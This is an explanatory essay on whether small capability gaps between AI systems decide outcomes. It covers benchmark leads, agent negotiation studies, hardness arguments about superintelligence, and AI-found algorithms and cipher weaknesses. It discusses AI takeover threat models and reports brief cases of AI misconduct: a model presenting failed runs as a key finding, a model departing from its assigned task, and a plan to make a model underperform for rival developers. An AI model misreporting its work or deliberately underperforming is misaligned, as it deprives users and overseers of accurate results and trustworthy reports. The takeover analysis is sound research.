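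If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources keep most of the influence. The assumption can fail in several ways. Developers may find it easier to train AI for goals that are easy to check, such as profit, than for what people really care about. People also need food and clean air, which an AI doesn't need and an enemy can threaten.

Being willing to risk disaster can also be an advantage. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally strong. Anna values winning at 3, Ben winning at 2 and a ruined world at 0. Ben values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. Each can try to seize control, which works 60% of the time and otherwise ruins the world. If neither tries, each has an even chance of winning. Anna moves first.

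- If she waits, Ben will try to seize control, since that is worth 1.8 to him and waiting is worth 1.5. Anna can then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- If she tries first, she can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- If she gives in, she gets 2.

Anna does best by giving in because, unlike Ben, she cares about what happens if she loses. Both can lose, so the game is not zero-sum and the strategy-stealing argument doesn't apply.

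In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that even a one-time advantage for harmful AI could make people lose much of the future's value, and that people may fail to copy strategies they can't understand. Christiano replied that people could leave the strategy to their own AI, with instructions to gather resources and keep people in control. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to a badly chosen AI.

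Agreements can prevent some of the waste in a race. Two civilisations that both want to use the stars for something would be better off if neither burned them for speed, so they have a reason to agree not to. No such deal is possible with a rival that wants expansion for its own sake and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The others would have to stop anyone from creating such a rival, which might require a dangerous amount of central control. A faster rival is less dangerous if stars are easy to defend, because it could then take only the stars that nobody had reached yet.

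## Competition between AI systems of nearly equal ability

The record for the most capable AI model now changes hands within months, and sometimes within days. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record with 169 points until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By 17 November Epoch rated a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about level with Fable 5.2.

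The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Calling it a 3% lead would be misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as in Elo ratings. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also some months behind the leaders.

Epoch now estimates the probability that one model is really more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2.

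### Ties that hide gaps, and the reverse

Epoch also gives models some of its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and people grade the results by hand. A model scores 100% if its work meets every requirement Epoch sets for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) followed in November.

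| Models | Capabilities index | Hand-graded work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (October) | Astra almost certainly ahead | 65% each |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 (November) | About level | 65% for Astra, 82% for Fable |

OpenAI's newer model scored about five points higher on the index than its predecessor but no higher on the hand-graded work.

Fable 5.2 missed 18% of the requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra missed 35%. Someone correcting Fable's work would therefore have about half as much to fix as someone correcting Astra's. This assumes every requirement takes the same effort, though models may meet the easy ones first. But none of the six models in the November test met the full standard on any task, so a manager who accepted only finished work would have rejected all of it.

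A small improvement is worth much more when it takes a model past the standard for acceptable work. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates making these charts.

All-or-nothing tests can also give similar models very different scores. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI agent's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a project had 20 steps and an agent had to get all of them right, success rates of about 91% and 88% per step would produce the first two figures.

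Systems with nearly equal overall scores can also have opposite strengths. Epoch first rated GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points ahead of Fable 5.1, but Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra was three points behind on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but also found it weak at software engineering.

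The tools given to a model can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI agents learn to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

### What a rating lead measures

Some public leaderboards give AI models Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The AA-3D leaderboard compares models on 55 tasks that involve building interactive 3D scenes. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 1,204. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, a 67-point lead means that a judge would prefer Fable's scene to Sonnet's about 60% of the time.

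The 95% confidence intervals run from 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and from 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet. Fable would win 52% of comparisons if its true lead were 14 points, the distance between the nearest ends of the intervals, and 67% if it were 121 points, the distance between the farthest ends.

A 60% preference for Fable's scenes over Sonnet's doesn't show how much better the winning scenes are, or whether either model's scenes are good enough to use. Fable's scenes might be slightly better on every task, with judges often unable to tell, or clearly better on 60% of tasks and clearly worse on the rest. At equal prices, a customer should always use Fable in the first case. In the second, the customer should choose a model for each task, and Sonnet would get 40% of the work.

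### Agents that haggle for people

Differences between models have direct financial consequences when AI agents negotiate with each other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 employees let agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

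Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants exchanged real goods based on the deals in one of the all-Opus markets, but didn't know which market was real until the end. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

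Opus got better prices than Haiku both as a seller and as a buyer. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus sold it and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also made about two more deals each.

If the price effects of each side switching from Haiku to Opus add up, they almost cancel when both switch, and the price rises by only 23 cents. Each side has a reason to pay for the better model, but neither gains much on price once both have it. Traders who buy faster equipment face the same problem.

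People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, 17 or more would have picked Opus about 17% of the time.

Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot, and the participants were volunteers. Opus and Haiku were also far from equal in ability, so price differences between models of similar ability might be smaller.

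### Equal rank, unequal bargains

That expectation may be wrong when the models come from different companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. One agent played a buyer who knew how much demand to expect, and the other played a seller who didn't. They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and a deal lost value with each round of delay.

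The table shows how much of the combined profit the first model in each pair received.

| Pair | As seller | As buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against the weaker GPT-5-mini | 65% | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max | 39% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 | 57% | 54% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 41% | 66% | 54% |

The last three pairs all match one company's flagship model against another's. Yet Gemini-3-Pro did as well against Qwen3-Max as GPT-5.2 did against a smaller model from the same company. Gemini opened with aggressive offers, while Qwen3-Max mostly added a small margin to its costs when selling.

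The cost of delay mattered more than the choice of model. Each agent's instructions stated how much both sides lost by waiting. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer got 71% of the profit if waiting cost the seller more and 40% if it cost the buyer more. In theory the shares should have been about 91% and 13%. The agents therefore split the profit more evenly than in theory, which limits how much an advantage is worth.

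In Project Deal, by contrast, telling agents to bargain aggressively did not significantly affect prices or the chance of a sale. Its instructions changed only the agents' style, while Liang and Xu's changed the penalty for waiting.

Other studies disagree about whether bigger models bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that they do, and that the seller's model affects the price more than the buyer's. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a clear trend with size among Google's Gemini models but not across all the models it tested.

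### When the first offer wins

Price and quality matter little if an agent accepts the first offer it receives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study how agents choose. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to find the cheapest place that met every requirement, and a meal that failed any of them was worth nothing.

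When the search tool showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents made worse choices with a realistic search tool. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with little time to reason, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

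All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. In such a market, a restaurant with slightly better food would gain little, while one with a slightly faster agent could take most of the orders, as the fastest traders do on a stock exchange. A customer's agent that waited a few seconds and compared all the offers would remove most of the advantage of speed, much as batch auctions do.

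### What customers pay for

Better AI models usually cost more. Shrout (2026) found in *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE* that, after weighting, Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer errors than Claude Opus 5 on a set of business tasks. But each correct answer from Fable 5.1 cost $2.46, nearly twice as much as one from Opus 5.

A more accurate model is worth a higher price only if errors are expensive enough. Suppose a cheap model fails 10% of tasks and a better one fails 5.8% but costs $1 more per task. The better model pays for itself if an error costs more than about $24. If both error rates fall tenfold, the better model still makes 42% fewer errors, but it pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $240.

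Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. Kan and colleagues similarly say that its price isn't justified for many tasks. Someone who uses several models can pick one for each task, unlike a railway, which has to match its neighbours' track width.

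Prices also suggest that no company's lead is secure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than the company charged for Fable 5.1. The new model is also up to 30% faster. A company's own models can compete with each other too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

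Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, the cost halves in a little over three months. A company that matches its rival's quality at half the price is therefore only about three months ahead.

However, a better model does not necessarily sell better, because customers who can't see that theirs is worse, like the people with Haiku agents, have little reason to switch.

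### Does a lead in AI research feed itself?

A lead of a few months could still grow if the best models speed up work on their successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested one part of this process. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

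If that trend continued, a lab whose model was two months ahead would get about 1.6 times as much out of its computing power for experiments. If a third of the research work depended on this efficiency and the rest went at the same speed in both labs, the leading lab would work about 14% faster overall, and its lead would grow by about four days a month. A rival with 60% more computing power for experiments would cancel the advantage.

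Models still do other parts of research badly. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Bogaart and colleagues accept that AI could speed up AI research and note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but treat that score as a single data point.

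The loop is also weaker if rivals can use the same model. Opus 5.5 is on sale, so a competing lab can use it to choose experiments too. Anthropic once planned to secretly make Fable 5 perform worse for people using it to develop competing AI, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, but dropped the plan. A lab that kept its strongest model for its own researchers would keep more of the advantage.

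### The case that small gaps would decide

AI agents can make far more decisions than people can, so small edges have more chances to add up. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. Suppose one seller's agent earns an average of $2.68 more per sale than a rival's, as Opus did against Haiku, and the difference on a single sale has a standard deviation of $15. If the differences are independent across sales, the first seller has about a 96% chance of being ahead after 100 sales. With a tenth of that edge, the seller would need 10,000 sales to have the same chance, which software could complete quickly.

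Thin margins also make a weaker agent's mistakes matter more. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compared agents across items of different value and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash, as a buyer, captured 17% of the possible gains when its price limit was lowest and 30% when it was highest. A buyer with a high limit has more room for mistakes. OpenAI's stronger o3 captured 44 to 50% at every level. Competition between sellers would tend to produce thin margins, which favor the stronger agent.

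Some prizes also go entirely to whoever crosses a threshold. Software companies publish security fixes before all users have received them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the weakness it repairs. Epoch researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, try this in offline tests. It broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome. They think a stronger model might succeed, and if so, a modest improvement would turn complete failure into success.

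### The case that they would not

The Firefox result also supports the opposite view, because a model some months behind the leaders was good enough. In many tasks, the leader's extra ability cannot improve the result. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models agreed 19.2% of the time to contracts that lost money for one side. The middle group did so 0.6% of the time and the flagships almost never, so further improvement would hardly reduce such errors.

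Rivals also tend to make the same mistakes, and an error gives neither side an edge if both make it equally often. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that most models relied on the same tactics and did not adjust them to the strength of their position. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models often conceded more when they had the advantage.

But copies of one model also share its weaknesses, and more deals don't average those out. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept only 21% of the profit against Gemini-3-Pro, and a company that used it for a million sales would make the same kind of concession every time. An opponent that finds such a weakness can exploit it in every deal, as amateurs exploited a weakness in the Go program KataGo. The result would then depend less on the models' average scores than on which side first finds a weakness in the other's model, and on how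 quickly the other side can replace that model.

A company gains less from a lead when competitors copy its advances quickly. If two companies swap the lead every two months and customers always use the better model, each company gets half the business over a year. A two-month lead matters much more when the prize is available only once, such as a ten-year government contract awarded while one company happens to be ahead.

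## Whether computational hardness limits a far more capable AI

Leading AI models are now so close in ability that they often tie, but the gap between people and a far more capable AI could be much wider. Some writers think the gap between people and AI will stay narrow because the important problems are too hard for any human or machine to solve well.

### Naam's argument

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam made this case against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design ever smarter AIs and the process runs away within moments. Naam argued that a problem's difficulty usually grows faster than its size. In chemistry, for example, a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and crudest methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size, so a system twice as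 large takes four times as long.

Suppose designing a mind of intelligence x also takes work proportional to x². A team with combined intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2. In the same time the team took, the AI can do twice as much work, enough to design a mind √2 times as intelligent as itself, an improvement of about 40%. The next improvement is 19% and the one after that is 9%. Together, all the improvements never more than double the first AI's intelligence.

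Gwern quotes an earlier version of the post, in which the AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, and objects that an AI could do better by copying itself. The newer version has a similar problem, because its ceiling exists only if every AI designs its successor from scratch. If each AI starts from its own design and does only the extra work, successive AIs are 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8 times as intelligent as the team, and the figure keeps rising by almost 2 each round. It reaches nearly 100 after 50 rounds. Under this rule intelligence has no ceiling, though Naam is right that it produces no takeoff, because progress is steady.

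Both calculations also keep computing power fixed, but Gwern expects a capable AI to acquire more of it. Naam's own example of a self-improving company is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. The time per doubling stayed roughly constant, so there was no takeoff, but decades of steady doubling far exceed the single doubling that the N² rule allows.

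Hertling (2014) replied in *The singularity is still closer than it appears* that the question is like estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### Gwern's eight steps

Naam's post is about AI that designs AI. Gwern extends the argument to everything an AI might do:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
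2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the rest.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together.
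8. Intelligent AI will therefore change little in the long run.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Gwern considers each of the first five questionable or false.

Step 1 relies on worst cases, but real problems are often much easier. Gwern cites a planning program that found a plan for a standard test problem with 1.46 million yes-or-no variables and more than 141 million constraints. People can also change a problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines on the floor, so its owner doesn't have to solve navigation in general.

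Step 3 is true only for some kinds of difficulty. For an agent that can now handle 100 items, the table shows how much larger a problem it can solve with a million times more computing power.

| Time needed for n items grows like | Items it can handle with a million times more computing power |
|---|---|
| n | 100 million |
| n² | 100,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 120 |

The last row fits Naam's argument well, but even there an agent that accepts approximate answers can go much further. Gwern adds that well-written code and specialised chips can make one agent's calculations many times faster than another's, even if both use methods whose running time grows in the same way.

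Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that a proof of P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that worked better than the imperfect ones people evolved, not a fast way to solve every NP-hard problem.

Step 7 doesn't account for how many copies of an AI can run at once. Naam expects the first smarter-than-human AI to be no match for the tens of thousands of people whose work produced it. But a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow, whereas a new human Go champion takes at least 15 years to train.

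### Where people stand below the ceiling

Computational hardness limits how close any agent can get to a perfect result, but it doesn't show how close people already are. Suppose the best possible score on a task is 100 and hardness keeps everyone, including a superintelligent AI, from scoring more than 99. The AI can then lead by at most one point if people score 98, but by as many as 39 if they score 60.

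Even if people perform close to the ceiling, a far more capable AI could still gain a large advantage, depending on how steeply the competition rewards the last few points of performance. Gwern makes a similar point by comparing animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously 11 times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to add less than the one before, yet people, unlike cats, have remade the planet.

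That comparison has a weakness. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people's ability to pass on knowledge matters more than how much cleverer one person is than one chimpanzee. If so, the steep reward came from knowledge accumulated over generations. AI systems might also gain from this, since copies of a program can share what one of them learns.

### Races, investments and delivery routes

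Gwern finds step 4 particularly doubtful and gives several examples of small advantages with large consequences. The examples work in different ways, and some are more convincing than others.

A sprinter can win a race by a hundredth of a second and take the whole prize, but a margin that small may be luck. If one sprinter is 0.01 seconds faster on average, and each runner's time has a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, the faster one wins only about 56% of their races. Gwern's five-game chess match is far more one-sided because the program's edge over Carlsen was already large.

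An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more money after 50 years. Compounding helps, but the extra percentage point is not a small edge, because it is a seventh of the other investor's return. It is also hard to earn reliably. If the yearly difference between their returns has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the better investor is ahead only about 62% of the time after ten years and 76% after 50. Still, an average gain of one point on a $100 billion fund is worth $1 billion a year, whether or not anyone else does better.

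The third example is a logistics company that removes the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning. For the haulier whose profit is 3% of revenue, cutting transport costs by 2% raises profit by 40%, but the company can make this saving only once, and rivals can buy the same software. Even a perfect planner can't save more on the same deliveries, but one that changed the deliveries, perhaps by moving a depot or offering customers a discount for a different day, could.

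Step 5 fails when advantages build up. Gwern mentions outcomes that are the product of several factors, such as a scientist's motivation, intelligence and creativity. With three factors, being 10% better at each gives 33% more output, and with ten it gives 159% more. Gains compound this way only if the factors multiply and none of them has a fixed limit. If the scientist can use a laboratory for only one day a week, more motivation may add nothing.

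### A faster algorithm with almost no value

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 3 and 4 do in the list −7, −2, 3, 4, 9. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps for n numbers. For decades nobody improved on n² by more than a power of the logarithm of n, and many researchers came to assume that nobody could. They similarly assumed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps.

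*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Claude instead found the new algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input.

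The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but calculates only the entries of the result that the problem requires. It repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller pieces and skips any that don't affect those entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

Researchers had already used reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another, to show that if 3SUM is hard, certain other problems must be hard too. Once one of those problems turned out to be easier than expected, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and many related problems.

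For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than n². Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For finding the shortest routes between a million places, the saving is 0.7%. These figures leave out constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the older methods are almost certainly faster on any list that fits in a computer.

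A company that had kept the algorithm secret would therefore have gained no advantage over its rivals. For decades people had used algorithms slower than the best possible, and they lost almost nothing in practice. Further progress could matter much more. If somebody lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.5, a list of a billion numbers would take about 30,000 times fewer steps.

Neither problem is NP-hard, so the discovery doesn't show that NP-hard problems are easy. But it is a reason to be cautious about any limit supported mainly by people's failure to find something better.

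### Breaking a cipher

In cryptography, a faster attack helps only if it can finish in a practical amount of time. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attack 1,000 times as fast would still take 11 billion years, so the cipher would be just as safe. But if an attack needed only 2⁶⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in about a second, and the attacker could read every message encrypted with that key.

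Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks of both kinds. One targets a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, this attack is 200 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier human work, which is like shortening the key by 8 to 10 bits. It doesn't endanger any system in use.

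The other attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that no production system depends on. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this attack recovers the keys of a weaker version of HAWK within a few hours, so anyone can confirm it by running the code. Experts have to check the AES result much more carefully, because its speedup is only a claim about how many steps an attack would take.

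On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their separate tests of unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. In this field, too, people had done less well than was possible, and this time the gap could matter a great deal. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American post-quantum standards are not affected.

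A complete break of a cipher exposes new messages only until the target changes ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The switch won't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and Gwern notes that spies can keep encrypted data until they can read it.

Hardness also protects only the cipher, so an attacker who can steal the key doesn't have to solve the hard problem. According to Gwern, the US National Security Agency has planted bugs in computers on their way to customers, tapped private cables between data centres, and exploited software flaws before anyone else knew of them.

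### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In a 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman give a different reason for expecting a far more capable AI to gain little. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, but doubt that this will help it much with long-range strategy, such as running a company for ten years. Such plans depend on many people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and small errors grow over time, as they do in weather forecasting.

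Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements ten times as precise then let a forecaster predict 6.6 days further ahead. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, so each extra day requires a larger increase in precision than the one before. Beyond some horizon, even the best model does no better than a simple rule, such as predicting average weather for the season.

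Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became heads of companies with 250 or more employees had scored only 0.85. They argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above average.

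But in the same figures, leaders of larger companies had higher scores. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees had scored 0.4 standard deviations above average and earned about a third as much as heads of the largest firms. We can't tell from these scores how well someone far outside the human range would do.

Their other point is that people will have AI too. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If extra foresight is worth little, the first firm should do almost as well. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is similar in that people can also use the same tools as their rivals.

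In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala agrees that prediction has limits but argues that people may be far from reaching them. An AI might also not need long plans. A firm that made thousands of slightly better short-term decisions would pull ahead of its competitors, like the delivery firm with shorter routes, and could change its plans whenever something unexpected happened.

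Human firms could use AI for those decisions too, so their disadvantage would depend on how much the human in charge slowed things down or overruled good advice. Chess is a discouraging example for people. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines alone, but Barak and Edelman say there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer helps. They would reply that companies face far more uncertainty than chess players.

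One reader of the essay objected that its argument has to rule out every long-range strategy that people couldn't match, since an AI would need only one. Another pointed out that scientists also make long-term plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

Barak and Edelman also expected long tasks to be difficult to learn by trial and error. If any step can lead to a dead end, as in a cyberattack, a long plan almost never succeeds, so the AI gets little feedback to learn from. The session that produced the 3SUM algorithm shows that AI can now work on one problem for a long time. It used 16 million tokens, which is about eight years of reading by Barak and Edelman's estimate that a worker reads two million tokens a year. But the result was a proof, which others could check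 as soon as it was finished, while nobody can check a ten-year business strategy that quickly.

### How much room there is above trained people

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply similar reasoning to individual tasks. They think few real tasks are like chess, where computers can go far beyond human performance. Forecasting an election involves chance that no forecaster can remove, and they predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

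Even when chance leaves little room for better forecasts, a small improvement can be valuable. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has an average error of 0.21, and a person who says 60% has one of 0.22. The difference is tiny because the average error changes little near the best forecast. But if the person sells for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 when the candidate wins, the perfect forecaster can buy it and make an average profit of 10 cents, or 17%. Many such bets on elections and other events would transfer a lot of money to the better forecaster.

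Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the person would also have a good forecasting program. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future work will be specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He also expects generative AI to play a part in most office work, as the internet already does, and points out that the internet has had only small effects on productivity.

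*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already wrong or soon will be. It also uses the history of chess to illustrate how such arguments may hold up over time. The cryptographic discoveries support the reply in one respect, because they show that AI can find important things experts have missed. But pure calculation has long mattered more in cryptography than in most jobs.

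Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that helps identify where people might fall far short of the best possible performance. Experts did well in fields such as chess, weather forecasting and accounting, where they face similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. They did badly in clinical psychology, student admissions, intelligence analysis and stockbroking.

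Poor results can mean that nobody could do much better, or that people never got the feedback they needed to learn. In student admissions, people clearly could have done better, because Dawes's equal weights predicted first-year grades much more accurately than the judges did with the same information. For stockbrokers, the best achievable accuracy is probably much lower, because competing traders have already moved prices to reflect most of what anyone can predict.
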